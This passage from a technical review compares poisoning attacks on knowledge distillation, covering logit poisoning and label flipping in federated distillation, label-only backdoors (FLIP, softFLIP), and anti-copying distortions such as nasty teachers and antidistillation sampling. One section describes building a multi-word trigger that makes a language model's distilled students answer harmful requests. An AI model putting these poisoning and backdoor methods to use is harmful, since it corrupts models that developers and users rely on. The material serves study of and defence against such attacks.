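The clearest advantage of raising a similar class is that the attacker needs fewer malicious clients to make it the most likely class in an average of probabilities. The next table gives the highest probability that the honest average can assign to the true class while the attack can still replace it as the most likely class. The calculation assumes that the least likely class has almost no probability and that the runner-up has all the probability not assigned to the true class, which is the best case for the attacker.

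| Share of malicious clients | Raising the least likely class | Raising the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 0.91 |

With 10% of clients malicious, raising the least likely of ten classes almost never changes the top class, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.10. At 45%, the choice of which class to raise matters only when the honest clients give the true class a probability between 0.82 and 0.91. Roux and colleagues' main experiments used a share of malicious clients at which raising an unlikely class has little disadvantage, so their results don't show that LMA or CPA would work well with only a few malicious clients.

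Raising an unlikely class distorts the relations between classes more than raising a similar one. If 45% of clients are malicious and put all their probability on dog, the average for the cat photograph is dog 0.56, cat 0.39, deer 0.04 and ship 0.02. The student learns the wrong answer, but it can still learn that cats and dogs are alike and ships are different. If the attackers choose ship instead, the average is ship 0.47, cat 0.39, dog 0.11 and deer 0.04, which makes ship look like the class most closely related to cat. The ratio of cat to deer is the same in both cases because the attackers put nothing on either class, so averaging shrinks the honest clients' probabilities for both by the same factor.

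Raising the unlikely class also makes the error slightly larger. In Roux and colleagues' bound on the gradient error, choosing ship instead of dog increases the distance between the honest and malicious averages for the cat photograph by about 14%. For a picture that honest clients classify as cat with probability 0.99, the increase is less than 1%.

These studies all report accuracy, which counts a cat classified as a dog and a cat classified as a ship as equally wrong. But a user may accept the first error as an ordinary mistake, while the second makes it obvious that something is wrong with the model. Which error is worse depends on what the model is for and whether the attacker wants the attack to be noticed.

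The server can also detect an attack more easily when it raises an unlikely class. For example, the server could measure cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Exchanging the logits of cat and dog gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the honest scores, while exchanging those of cat and ship gives 0.30. Honest clients will sometimes mistake a cat for a dog too, but a client that keeps classifying cats as ships stands out. Choosing a similar class hides the attack less well when the attacker uses extreme predictions, because putting probability 1 on dog for every cat is also unusual.

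Tang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that PCFDLA is hard to detect. They plotted simplified versions of the malicious and honest clients' models and found little difference. The models should look alike, because PCFDLA doesn't corrupt the malicious clients' own training. The server receives only the falsified scores, and the plot doesn't show how much those differ from honest ones.

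Attackers can make either choice less visible by weakening it. Roux and colleagues' Hiding In Plain Sight (HIPS) method limits false predictions to mixtures of the honest clients' predictions. For LMA and CPA, the attacker's best option under this limit is to copy one honest client's prediction. If one honest client gives a cat picture an unusually high probability of being a ship, all the malicious clients can repeat that prediction. Under plain averaging, the HIPS versions do less damage than the original attacks.

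### A test that varies only similarity

None of these papers changes the similarity of the target class while keeping everything else the same, and a search of later work found no test that does. Tang and colleagues also tested PCFDLA with different data distributions, numbers of clients, model designs and sizes of S. As they increased S, accuracy gradually fell by about 20%, but the target was always the runner-up. In their appendices, Roux and colleagues vary the number of clients, the number of rounds and the server's aggregation rule. Dhasade and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, used predictions of equal strength, but no student trained on them.

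The closest experiment is the label flipping in Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues' *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They chose pairs of classes by how often a clean model confused them. On CIFAR-10, that model mistook 200 dogs for cats, 56 automobiles for trucks and only 16 airplanes for birds. Malicious clients then trained on data in which every example of the first class was labeled as the second, and the server averaged the clients' model weights.

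Tolpegin and colleagues found that relabelling airplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in four of six settings, even though dogs and cats are more similar. They measured damage by how many more pictures of the relabelled class the final model got wrong, and they conclude that a pair of classes that is often confused isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

Their results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, suggest that the share of malicious clients matters. The clean model mistook trousers for dresses only 18 times. With 20% of clients malicious, relabelling trousers as dresses reduced the share of trousers that the model recognised by 2.4 percentage points. With 30%, the reduction was 40.3 points, more than for either of the other two pairs, both of which the clean model confused more often. This fits the calculation that an attack using an unlikely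 class needs more attackers but can then do as much damage.

The comparison is only suggestive, because changing the pair also changes the class under attack. Trousers may be easier to recognise than coats or shirts, whatever wrong label the attacker gives them. A proper test would attack the same class each time and change only the wrong label.

Some designers of label-flipping attacks have nevertheless assumed that models learn a wrong label more easily when the wrong class and the true class have similar features, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind LMA and CPA. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes one such attack, which computes the centre of each class in the model's feature space and relabels the victim class as its nearest neighbour.

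An experiment to settle this could use FedDistill with CIFAR-10, since clients can't send oversized scores and the server has no true labels to correct the false ones. For each picture, every malicious client would put probability 1 on the wrong class that a fixed table assigns to the picture's true class. One table would pair similar classes, such as cat with dog and automobile with truck. Another would assign each class a dissimilar one, and several random tables would cover the cases in between. Every table should use each class as a target exactly once, so that no table favours one class overall.

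Every version of the experiment would give the attackers the same information and use equally strong and consistent false labels. The experimenters could vary the share of malicious clients from about 5% to 45%. They would need to measure overall accuracy, the wrong answers given for each class, and the distance between false and honest uploads. Repeating the experiment with a true-label term in the student's loss would show whether the same choice works best in systems such as FedCache.

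The averaging calculation predicts that similar targets will do more damage than dissimilar ones when few clients are malicious, and that this advantage will shrink as the share of malicious clients grows. Dissimilar targets could do more damage at high shares if they also cause errors in a second class. Two runs per setting would be too few to tell which does more damage. If results varied as much as LMA's did on CIFAR-10, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 46 runs of each version.

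## How this differs from label flipping and data poisoning

Label flipping replaces the hard labels of training examples with wrong ones, as the malicious clients in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments did with their own training pictures. FDLA, LMA and CPA are logit poisoning attacks, in which malicious clients change only the predictions they upload. Data poisoning adds or alters training examples, and may change the pictures as well as the labels. Many papers, including Tolpegin and colleagues', count label flipping as a form of data poisoning. An attacker can also corrupt a teacher's weights and publish the model, as in the backdoor attacks on downloaded teachers.

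| | What the attacker alters | When | What one example can carry | Can it change each round? | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Stored hard labels | Before training | One wrong class | Only after the model retrains | Correct pictures with wrong labels |
| Data poisoning | Training examples, including pictures | Before training | A wrong class and a pattern in the picture | Only after the model retrains | Altered or mislabelled examples |
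| Poisoned teacher | The teacher's weights | While the teacher trains | A full soft label | Not once the attacker has published it | Normal accuracy, and outputs that match the weights |
| Logit poisoning | Finished scores or soft labels | Between the teacher's computation and the student's training | A full soft label, or raw scores of any size | Yes, immediately | Clean data and a working model whose outputs differ from those the student received |

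The last column assumes that an auditor can inspect everything, but in federated learning the server can't see the clients' training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that malicious clients therefore don't need to make their poisoned examples look correctly labelled.

Overall accuracy may also reveal little. When 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, Tolpegin and colleagues' model stopped recognising dogs altogether, but its accuracy on all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

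### A flipped label is one corner

With four classes, the possible soft labels for the cat photograph form a tetrahedron. Its corners are the hard labels, which put all the probability on one class. Someone who flips the label can only move the target from the cat corner to another corner, while someone who falsifies a soft label can choose any point in the tetrahedron. Even if every probability must be a whole percentage, there are 176,851 possible soft labels, and cat has the highest probability in roughly a quarter of them.

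A soft label can mislead the student even when it gives the correct class, cat, the highest probability. Suppose the false soft label is cat 0.50, dog 0.07, deer 0.03 and ship 0.40. The table compares how this label and a label flipped to ship push the half-trained student's logits at T = 1.

| | cat | dog | deer | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
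| Push from the flipped label | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Push from the false soft label | +0.10 | −0.23 | −0.17 | +0.30 |

The soft label would pass a check that its top class matches the true label, but its largest effect on the student is still to raise the ship logit. If the student fits this soft label, its cat logit will be only 0.22 higher than its ship logit, compared with 3.15 for the uncorrupted label. A slightly unusual cat could then be enough to change the student's answer. Ullah and Khojasteh's altered outputs show that this can do serious damage.

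A flipped label, which puts all the probability on one wrong class, shifts the student more than a softer corrupted label does, so an attacker who doesn't care about detection may still prefer it. LMA and CPA use labels with all the probability on one class for every image. When a server averages raw logits, the attacker isn't limited to valid probability distributions.

### How a flipped label reaches the student

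In federated distillation, a malicious client's flipped labels affect other clients only through its model's predictions. The client must first train its model on the flipped labels, and that training can weaken the error.

Suppose the client relabels a random 30% of its cats as dogs. The relabeled cats don't differ systematically from the rest, so the model learns the average of the labels. For the cat photograph, its prediction moves from cat 0.70 and dog 0.20 to about cat 0.49 and dog 0.41. Dog becomes the more likely class only if the client relabels more than 36% of its cats.

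Relabelling every cat avoids this problem, but a client that otherwise follows the normal procedure also trains on the server's average. With FedCache's distillation weight of 1.5 and an honest average, the client's best fit for the cat photograph is (1 + 1.5 × 0.20)/2.5 = 0.52 for dog and 0.42 for cat. If 30% of clients flip labels this way, dog rises from 0.20 to about 0.30 in the server's next average. If the same clients upload probability 1 for dog instead, it rises to 0.44. One third of the clients can make dog the top class by uploading false probabilities, while flipping labels would take 83%.

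Most of that difference comes from the client's continued training on honest predictions. If the client ignores the server's average and relabels every cat, it uploads about 0.90 for dog, and 36% of the clients are enough. But this client has changed the training procedure as well as its data. Tolpegin and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the training data on a device but not the software that runs the training, and they point out that even a non-expert could carry out such an attack.

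Yu and colleagues criticise earlier studies of distillation systems for testing them with attacks designed for systems that share model weights. Cronus, one of the distillation systems, withstood label flipping and three other attacks, and FedGEMS also resisted attacks of this type. Yu and colleagues argue that these results give little evidence of how the systems would handle an attacker who targets the logits directly. Their own attack did more damage than label flipping, as the calculation would suggest. But it also enlarged its scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of label flipping's effect was lost in passing through the client's model.

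Label flipping also takes longer to change, because the client's model has to be retrained. An attacker who falsifies the client's scores can choose a different wrong class each round, or go back to uploading the model's real predictions. With flipped labels, the attacker must wait for the model to learn the new ones, and the model may keep making the old mistakes after the correct labels are restored.

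### Flips between similar classes

*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes one label-flipping attack that picks the nearest class in feature space and another that picks the wrong label with the smallest gradient. If a model gives the uncorrupted probabilities for the cat photograph, the label with the smallest gradient is dog. The second attack therefore tends to choose the second most likely class, as FDLA and PCFDLA do.

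In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues found that frequently confused pairs of classes aren't necessarily more vulnerable to label flipping in systems that average model weights. With 10% of clients malicious, recall fell by almost the same amount for the relabelled class in all three CIFAR-10 pairs they tested. It fell by 6.3 percentage points for airplanes relabelled as birds, 6.2 for automobiles relabelled as trucks, and 6.1 for dogs relabelled as cats. Recall for the class used as the wrong label rose by 1.6 points for birds, 2.3 for trucks and 3.0 for cats, with the largest gain in the pair that a clean model confused most often. A model that predicts "cat" more readily also correctly identifies some cats it would otherwise have called dogs, so flipping labels between similar classes partly offsets the damage it causes.

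A different measurement from the same experiments favours similar pairs. Only five of the 50 clients took part in each round, so the last round sometimes included no malicious clients. The table compares the share of the relabelled class that the final model recognised with and without malicious clients in the last round.

| Flip | Times a clean model made this mistake | No malicious client in last round | At least one | Difference |
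|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 82.5% | 73.9% | 8.6 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 73.1% | 57.5% | 15.6 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 96.3% | 84.3% | 11.9 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 89.6% | 51.5% | 38.1 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 73.2% | 49.8% | 23.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference grows with how often a clean model confuses the two classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the least confused pair also has the smallest difference, but the middle pair has the largest. Each pair's ten runs were split into two groups, so each average may rest on only a few runs. The results suggest that similarity may matter more for the immediate effect of false labels than for the damage that remains later. When the attackers stopped after round 75 of 200, the model usually recovered quickly and ended with about the same accuracy on the relabelled class as an unattacked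 model.

Label noise, meaning wrong labels whether or not anyone intended them, should follow the same arithmetic as random flips. If a model learns the true frequencies of the labels, relabelling 36% of cats as dogs is enough to make dog the top prediction for the cat photograph, while making ship the top prediction would require relabelling 48% of cats as ships. For pictures that an uncorrupted model classifies with near certainty, the figure is close to 50% for either class. A search found no study that measured whether label noise between similar classes affects a distilled student differently from the same amount of noise between dissimilar classes. More recent evidence about similar pairs comes from backdoor attacks.

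### Backdoors planted through labels alone

A conventional backdoor attack adds a trigger to some training pictures and changes their labels to the attacker's class. Jha and colleagues showed that changing the labels can be enough. Their method, FLIP, leaves every training picture unaltered, so the model never sees the trigger during training. Designing the labels takes three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on conventionally poisoned data, for example pictures of trucks with the trigger and the label "deer", and saves their weights during training.
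2. The attacker adjusts soft labels for the unaltered pictures until a training step on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as a step on the poisoned pictures.
3. The attacker picks the pictures whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class and gives them that class as a hard label.

The second step minimises

‖θ_L − θ_P‖² / ‖θ_P − θ‖²

where θ is the expert's saved weights, θ_P the weights after a step on the poisoned pictures, and θ_L the weights after a step on the unaltered pictures with the new labels. If this were zero at every step, training on the false labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. A label can steer training in this way because it sets the push on every logit for its picture, and the pushes from many pictures add up.

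On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels made a 32-layer network classify 99.4% of trucks with a wave-like trigger as deer. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen trucks as deer made the network classify only 16.2% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Relabelling 5,000 raised this to 94.9%, but that is every truck in the training set, so the model would probably have called most trucks deer even without the trigger.

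FLIP's success depends heavily on the trigger and on how many of the training pictures the attacker knows. A trigger that altered three pixels worked on only 29.9% of trucks, even with 1,500 changed labels. With the wave-like trigger and 1,500 changed labels, the success rate was 21.8% when the attacker knew a fifth of the training pictures and 74.1% when they knew two fifths. The attacker didn't need to know the network's design. Labels designed with a 32-layer network worked on 98.0% of trucks when the victim trained an 18-layer one.

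The soft-label version, softFLIP, skips the rounding in the third step. It mixes the adjusted soft labels with the true labels, and a larger weight on the true labels weakens the attack. Jha and colleagues also tested the same labels after rounding them to a single class. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for the wave-like trigger.

| Weight on the true label | 18-layer student, soft | 18-layer student, rounded | 32-layer student, soft | 32-layer student, rounded |
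|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.1 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 33.6 | 3.9 | 25.3 | 29.2 |

The 18-layer student learned the backdoor more reliably from the soft labels than from the rounded ones, by about 30 points at the two highest weights. For the 32-layer student, rounding made little difference. The extra information in a soft label can therefore help an attacker, but doesn't always.

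These results don't show whether softFLIP can pass a backdoor to a student when every soft label puts the true class first. In the paper's main description, softFLIP mixes probabilities, so any weight above 0.5 on the true label would keep the true class on top. Rounding would then restore every true label and remove the attack. But the rounded labels still worked on 99% of trucks at a weight of 0.8, so some of them must have had a wrong class on top. This could happen if softFLIP averages logits before mixing them with the true labels, as an appendix describes.

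### What an audit of the labels finds

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how well someone can find FLIP's false labels before training the final model. One check compares each picture's label with the labels of the most similar pictures. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

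The result depended on which model's features the auditor used to compare pictures. For labels designed to get dogs classified as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from a model trained on the false labels. That model had already learned to place the mislabelled pictures in their false class. The check scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without the dataset's labels.

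Dey and Islam then found suspicious pictures with a more effective check, which compares each picture with the average features of each class. They deleted those pictures and retrained the model. They also counted how many pictures of the first class could be given the second class's label without looking suspicious, which was possible when at least half of the pictures most similar to them already had that label. The attacker changed 1,500 labels in each case.

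| Attack | Pictures that could take the false label unnoticed | Success before the audit | Success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car → truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat → dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog → cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Similarity between the classes made the false labels harder to find, because a dog that looks like a cat doesn't stand out with the label "cat". It didn't make the backdoor easier to plant. Before the audit, the attack worked slightly better on trucks and deer than on cats and dogs, even though a model trained on correct labels already mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. The success rate after the audit didn't rise with the number of pictures that looked like the other class, and only one pair of classes had no such pictures, so Dey and Islam treat the count as a rough yes-or-no test.

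SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, removed 10,000 pictures, and the dog → cat attack still succeeded 51.3% of the time. Dey and Islam's audit removed 2,728 pictures. But when an attacker who knew how the method works chose which dogs to relabel, the audit found only 1.4% of the false labels.

Dey and Islam's audits examine hard labels. If someone applied them only to the top class of each soft label, a false label that gave an image of a cat 0.50 for cat and 0.40 for ship would look correct.

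### Teachers that pass on a hidden behaviour

An attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher doesn't control the student's labels directly. The teacher has to produce misleading soft labels on whatever ordinary examples the student's trainer chooses, while staying accurate enough that people will use it.

Earlier attacks on image classifiers achieved this by training stand-in students during the attack and adjusting the trigger until the backdoor passed to them. Wang and Zhao question how much of the reported success came from the backdoor, because they found that many of these triggers were strong enough to mislead untampered models. Their own attack combines the gentle fine-tuning described earlier with "weak" triggers, which must barely change how often an untampered model chooses the attacker's class, for example by raising it at most ten percentage points.

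Backdoors in language models tend to disappear during distillation, as conventional ones in image classifiers do. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing backdoors designed to make a model answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers answered 10% to 93% of these requests, while their students answered fewer than 6% after distillation on a common set of harmless instructions. The triggers were words or phrases that appeared in at most about 1% of those instructions, so the teachers' outputs revealed little about the backdoor.

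De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor triggered by several words that are each common but rarely appear together. The teacher behaves normally unless all the words are present, but each one slightly shifts its probabilities towards the hidden behaviour. A student trained on those probabilities can learn to associate the words with that behaviour without seeing the full trigger or a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on up to about 60% of requests to the student. Students of untampered teachers answered about 10% of harmful requests without a trigger, or about 20% after training on mathematics, so not all of the 60% is due to the backdoor.

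The attacker needs some idea of which instructions the student's trainer will use, although the backdoor sometimes also passed to students trained on other datasets. This assumes less than softFLIP, whose attacker chooses the label for each training picture.

### Where logit poisoning begins

The most direct way to tell these attacks apart is to rerun the supposed source model and compare its outputs with those the student received. If they differ, and ordinary causes such as rounding don't explain it, someone changed the outputs after the model computed them, which is logit poisoning. If they match but are misleading, the problem is in the model or its training data.

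FDLA is a logit-poisoning attack, because Tang and colleagues' malicious clients train their models normally and then rearrange the scores before uploading them. A client that trains on flipped labels and uploads its model's predictions unchanged is label flipping, even if the server receives the same false prediction.

softFLIP can be on either side. Jha and colleagues present it as a risk of using a shared teacher, but their attack designs the soft labels themselves, not a model that would produce them. Someone who controls a prediction service or a file of stored soft labels can insert them directly, which is logit poisoning. To deliver them through a downloaded model, the attacker would also have to train a teacher that gives those soft labels for the student's pictures, which would make it a poisoned teacher.

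Roux and colleagues note that any attack on FedDistill's predictions also works in ordinary federated learning, because a malicious client can use the false predictions as training targets and send the resulting gradient. Manipulating a client's model or updates directly like this is usually called model poisoning. Attacks that rely on false gradients don't generally carry over to FedDistill, because its server accepts only predictions.

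A server in federated distillation usually can't run the comparison, because it has neither the client's model nor its data. If a client reports dog for a picture of a cat, it may have flipped its labels or rearranged its scores, or it may be honest but have a poor model. The server can only judge the prediction and whether the client repeats the mistake.

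## Teachers that distort their outputs to prevent copying

A company that sells predictions has a reason to falsify its soft labels. A customer can send it thousands of pictures, record the probabilities it returns and distil a student from them, copying the model without paying to build it. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, note that an earlier attack copied commercial image services for as little as $30. Ullah and Khojasteh point to a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude.

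Such a model is the copier's only teacher, so no undistorted predictions dilute the false ones. But the owner's paying customers still need the right answer. If the true class keeps the highest probability, a student that matched every soft label exactly would classify all the training pictures correctly, whatever its temperature or distillation weight. The owner must therefore rely on the student fitting the labels imperfectly and making mistakes on new pictures.

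Withholding the probabilities is simpler than distorting them, but it often achieves little. When Orekondy and colleagues' service returned only the top class, the best copy of a CIFAR-10 model lost 0.2 points of accuracy. The loss reached 23.4 points on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Withholding also hurts honest customers who need the model's confidence scores.

### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built the distortion into the model's weights. They first train a normal network and freeze it. They then train a second network of the same design, the "nasty teacher", to minimise

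CE − ω·T²·KL(nasty, normal)

The first part rewards correct answers, and the second rewards soft labels that differ from the normal network's. The weight ω was between 0.004 and 0.01. The temperature T was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the factor T² gave the second part much more weight than ω alone would.

The students trained on both the true labels and the teacher's outputs. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the pairs.

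| Dataset | Teacher → student | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Student alone | Student of normal | Student of nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → 5-layer network | 95.13 | 94.56 | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 94.56 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → ShuffleNetV2 | 77.44 | 77.42 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 77.44 | 77.42 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
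| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 → ResNet-18 | 81.85 | 80.26 | 77.44 | 80.84 | 68.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 → ShuffleNetV2 | 58.73 | 57.77 | 55.74 | 58.09 | 23.16 |

Every student trained by a nasty teacher did worse than the same student trained without a teacher, by 1.72 to 67.57 points. According to the paper's introduction, nasty teachers themselves lose less than one point, but three of the seven lost more than that, and one lost 2.60.

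The largest drops in accuracy were all in MobileNetV2, which ended between 1% and 4% with every nasty teacher. Ma and colleagues suggest that small networks depend more on their teachers. Accuracy that low on 100 or 200 classes looks more like a failure of training than confusion between particular classes, and a copier would notice it at once. Since these copiers already had true labels, they could have stopped distilling and lost only the benefit of a normal teacher, which was at most about four percentage points.

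Ma and colleagues looked at the softened outputs for a few CIFAR-10 pictures. The normal teacher's probabilities had a single peak, while the nasty teacher's had several. For example, bird and dog might both score highly on the same picture. Ma and colleagues suggest that these multiple peaks give the student a "false sense of generalization" by teaching it that unrelated classes are alike, but they don't test this hypothesis separately.

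The training objective favours unrelated classes. Suppose the nasty teacher lowers cat to 0.50 for the cat photograph and puts 0.40 on one wrong class. At T = 1, the KL part of the objective is 0.11 if that class is dog and 0.77 if it is ship, because the normal teacher assigns ship a much lower probability. But a second peak also reduces the true class's lead, so the students' drop in accuracy could come from the size of the peak and not from the class it falls on.

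*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) showed that the defence can be undone. It reports improving what students learn from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. If that figure is in percentage points, it must come from students whose training had collapsed. Adding it to MobileNetV2's results on CIFAR-100 would give 70% to 72%, slightly above what that network reached with no teacher.

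Jandial and colleagues attribute the damage to two features of the nasty teacher's outputs. Some wrong classes score almost as high as the right one, and the rest score so low that the student learns almost nothing from them. They recovered useful relations between classes from the same outputs, so the distortion had obscured that information without removing it.

### Distortions aimed at the copier's gradient

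The nasty teacher's outputs differ from normal ones as much as possible, but a large difference may not harm a student much. Orekondy and colleagues instead choose each distortion by its effect on the copier's next training step. They alter the model's output probabilities without changing its weights.

With cross-entropy, a training step on soft label q moves the copier's weights in the direction

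u(q) = Σ qᵢ·gᵢ

where gᵢ is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of class i. Orekondy and colleagues look for an altered soft label q′ that maximises

2·(1 − cos of the angle between u(q′) and u(q))

while keeping the distance between q′ and q below a limit, ε. They call this maximising angular deviation, or MAD. The owner doesn't know the copier's weights, so a stand-in network supplies the directions gᵢ. An untrained network with fixed random weights worked best.

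To find q′, the program tries putting all the probability on each class and picks the class that gives the largest angle. It then mixes the undistorted soft label with that class, giving the class as much weight as ε allows. The result has the same form as a federated average in which every malicious client puts all its probability on the same class, so a large enough weight on that class changes the top answer.

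A small calculation suggests that the method tends to choose the least likely class. Suppose the stand-in network gives all four classes a probability of 0.25, and consider only its last layer. Putting all the probability on dog then turns the training step by 96°, on deer by 113° and on ship, the least likely class, by 118°. The earlier layers could change this order. The least likely class also gives the largest loss in Roux and colleagues' LMA attack.

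Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four ways of copying them, each with 50,000 queries. When the defense lowered the service's own accuracy by one or two points, the copies' accuracy fell by 30 to 53% on MNIST and by 13 to 28% on the bird pictures. They also report multiplying a copier's error rate by up to 85. An error rate can grow that much only if it starts below about 1.2%, and the best MNIST copy was the only undefended copy that accurate.

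A variant, MAD-argmax, requires the top class to stay the same. Without that requirement, some customers get wrong answers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) places the basic method among the defences that give up some accuracy for more protection.

*How to Steer Your Adversary* uses a target direction instead of the angle. The owner picks a direction z for the copier's weights and maximises the inner product u(q′)·z, again with a limit ε on the total change in the probabilities. Since u(q′) is a weighted sum, each class has a fixed value, gᵢ·z. The paper proves that the best distortion adds at most ε/2 to the class with the highest value and takes the same amount from the classes with the lowest. MAD's search, by contrast, is a heuristic.

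The target direction, z, can be the opposite of the training step that undistorted outputs would produce. But that direction differs from picture to picture, so the changes to the weights from two pictures can cancel. The paper's recommended method uses the same z for every picture, a direction in which all the weights increase. This direction is arbitrary, but the changes add up, and the method worked better. Consistent false labels did more damage than random ones in federated distillation for the same reason.

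The table shows the copier's error in per cent when each defence is allowed to raise the service's own error by one percentage point. The copier sends pictures of the same kinds of objects the service was trained on. "Random" mixes in a randomly chosen wrong class, and adaptive misinformation mixes in answers from a deliberately wrong network when a query looks unusual.

| Dataset | No defence | Random | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | Gradient redirection |
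|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| CUB200 | 40.3 | 48.5 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 54.1 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the class by its gradient works clearly better than choosing at random, which has almost no effect. On CUB200, random classes do more than half as much damage as gradient redirection. Adaptive misinformation is sometimes more effective than gradient redirection. When the service is allowed to lose five points on CUB200, it raises the copier's error to 66.8%, compared with 60.7% for gradient redirection.

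Small distortions do little to prevent copying. If the teacher changes the probabilities for each picture by a total of 0.1 on average, the copier's error on CIFAR-10 rises only from 9.0% to 9.5%. A total change of 0.5, which moves a quarter of the probability to other classes, raises the error to 15.5%.

The paper also used altered probabilities to plant a specific behaviour in the copy. An owner who knew all of the copier's weights could make the copy unusually confident in a chosen class for one secret picture, which might later help prove the theft. As with softFLIP's backdoors, the student never trained on that picture.

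### Clients that hide their models from the server

In federated distillation, the server can be the one copying. Wan, Gao and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, study a server that runs the training correctly but also uses each client's logits to build a copy of that client's private model. The server receives only the logits for unlabelled public pictures. The copying worked even when those pictures were largely unrelated to the client's own data, and using logits from earlier rounds improved the copy.

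Their defence, FedLP, has the client alter its logits before uploading them, in the direction that most hinders the server's copy while preserving the joint training as far as possible. Earlier protections added random noise, which Wan and colleagues say greatly reduced accuracy. They report that FedLP balances privacy and accuracy better than earlier defences.

This client has a harder task than a prediction service, because the same logits must mislead one student and teach others. One possible advantage is that the server receives each client's logits separately, while the other clients train on the average, where distortions that differ between clients partly cancel.

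FedLP also makes honest clients harder to distinguish from malicious ones. A client that protects itself this way uploads scores that its model didn't compute, as a poisoner does, and the server can't determine its motive from the scores.

### Misleading text from language models

Most users of a language model receive its text but not its probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from its probabilities for the next token. Someone copying the model trains a student on the finished text. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

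Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change which tokens the model picks. They add a term to the teacher's score for each possible token:

ln p_teacher(token)/T + λ·Δ(token)

The strength λ sets how much the added term counts. Computing Δ requires a small proxy model and a slightly worse copy of it, made by moving the proxy's weights in the direction that raises its loss on, for example, mathematics problems. Δ is the log-probability that the worse copy gives the token minus the log-probability that the original proxy gives it, divided by the size of the move. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training the proxy on that token would, to a first approximation, make the proxy worse. Each token needs only two extra runs of the proxy.

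In their tests on mathematics problems, the teacher had 7 billion weights, and the proxy and student were different models with about 3 billion each. The teacher could still answer 70% of the problems correctly while producing traces that made the student worse than it had been before distillation. Raising the temperature alone made the traces that harmful only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

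The distortion can be easy to see. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows traces with random tokens inserted or one character repeated over and over. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the model sometimes switched to another language in the middle of an English problem. Such traces would poorly serve a customer who reads the reasoning, even if the final answer were right.

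The harm to the student may not last. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave students further training that rewarded correct answers. They tested three strengths of distortion, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the further training, students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student trained on undistorted traces. These students also did better than one trained with rewards alone, so the distorted traces had taught them something useful. The damage persisted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very badly.

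*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the traces. It reports that students' scores on a general knowledge test fell to about 10%, close to guessing. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all the earlier studies they know of measured students immediately after distillation, so results like this could overstate the protection.

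### Keeping the top answer fixed

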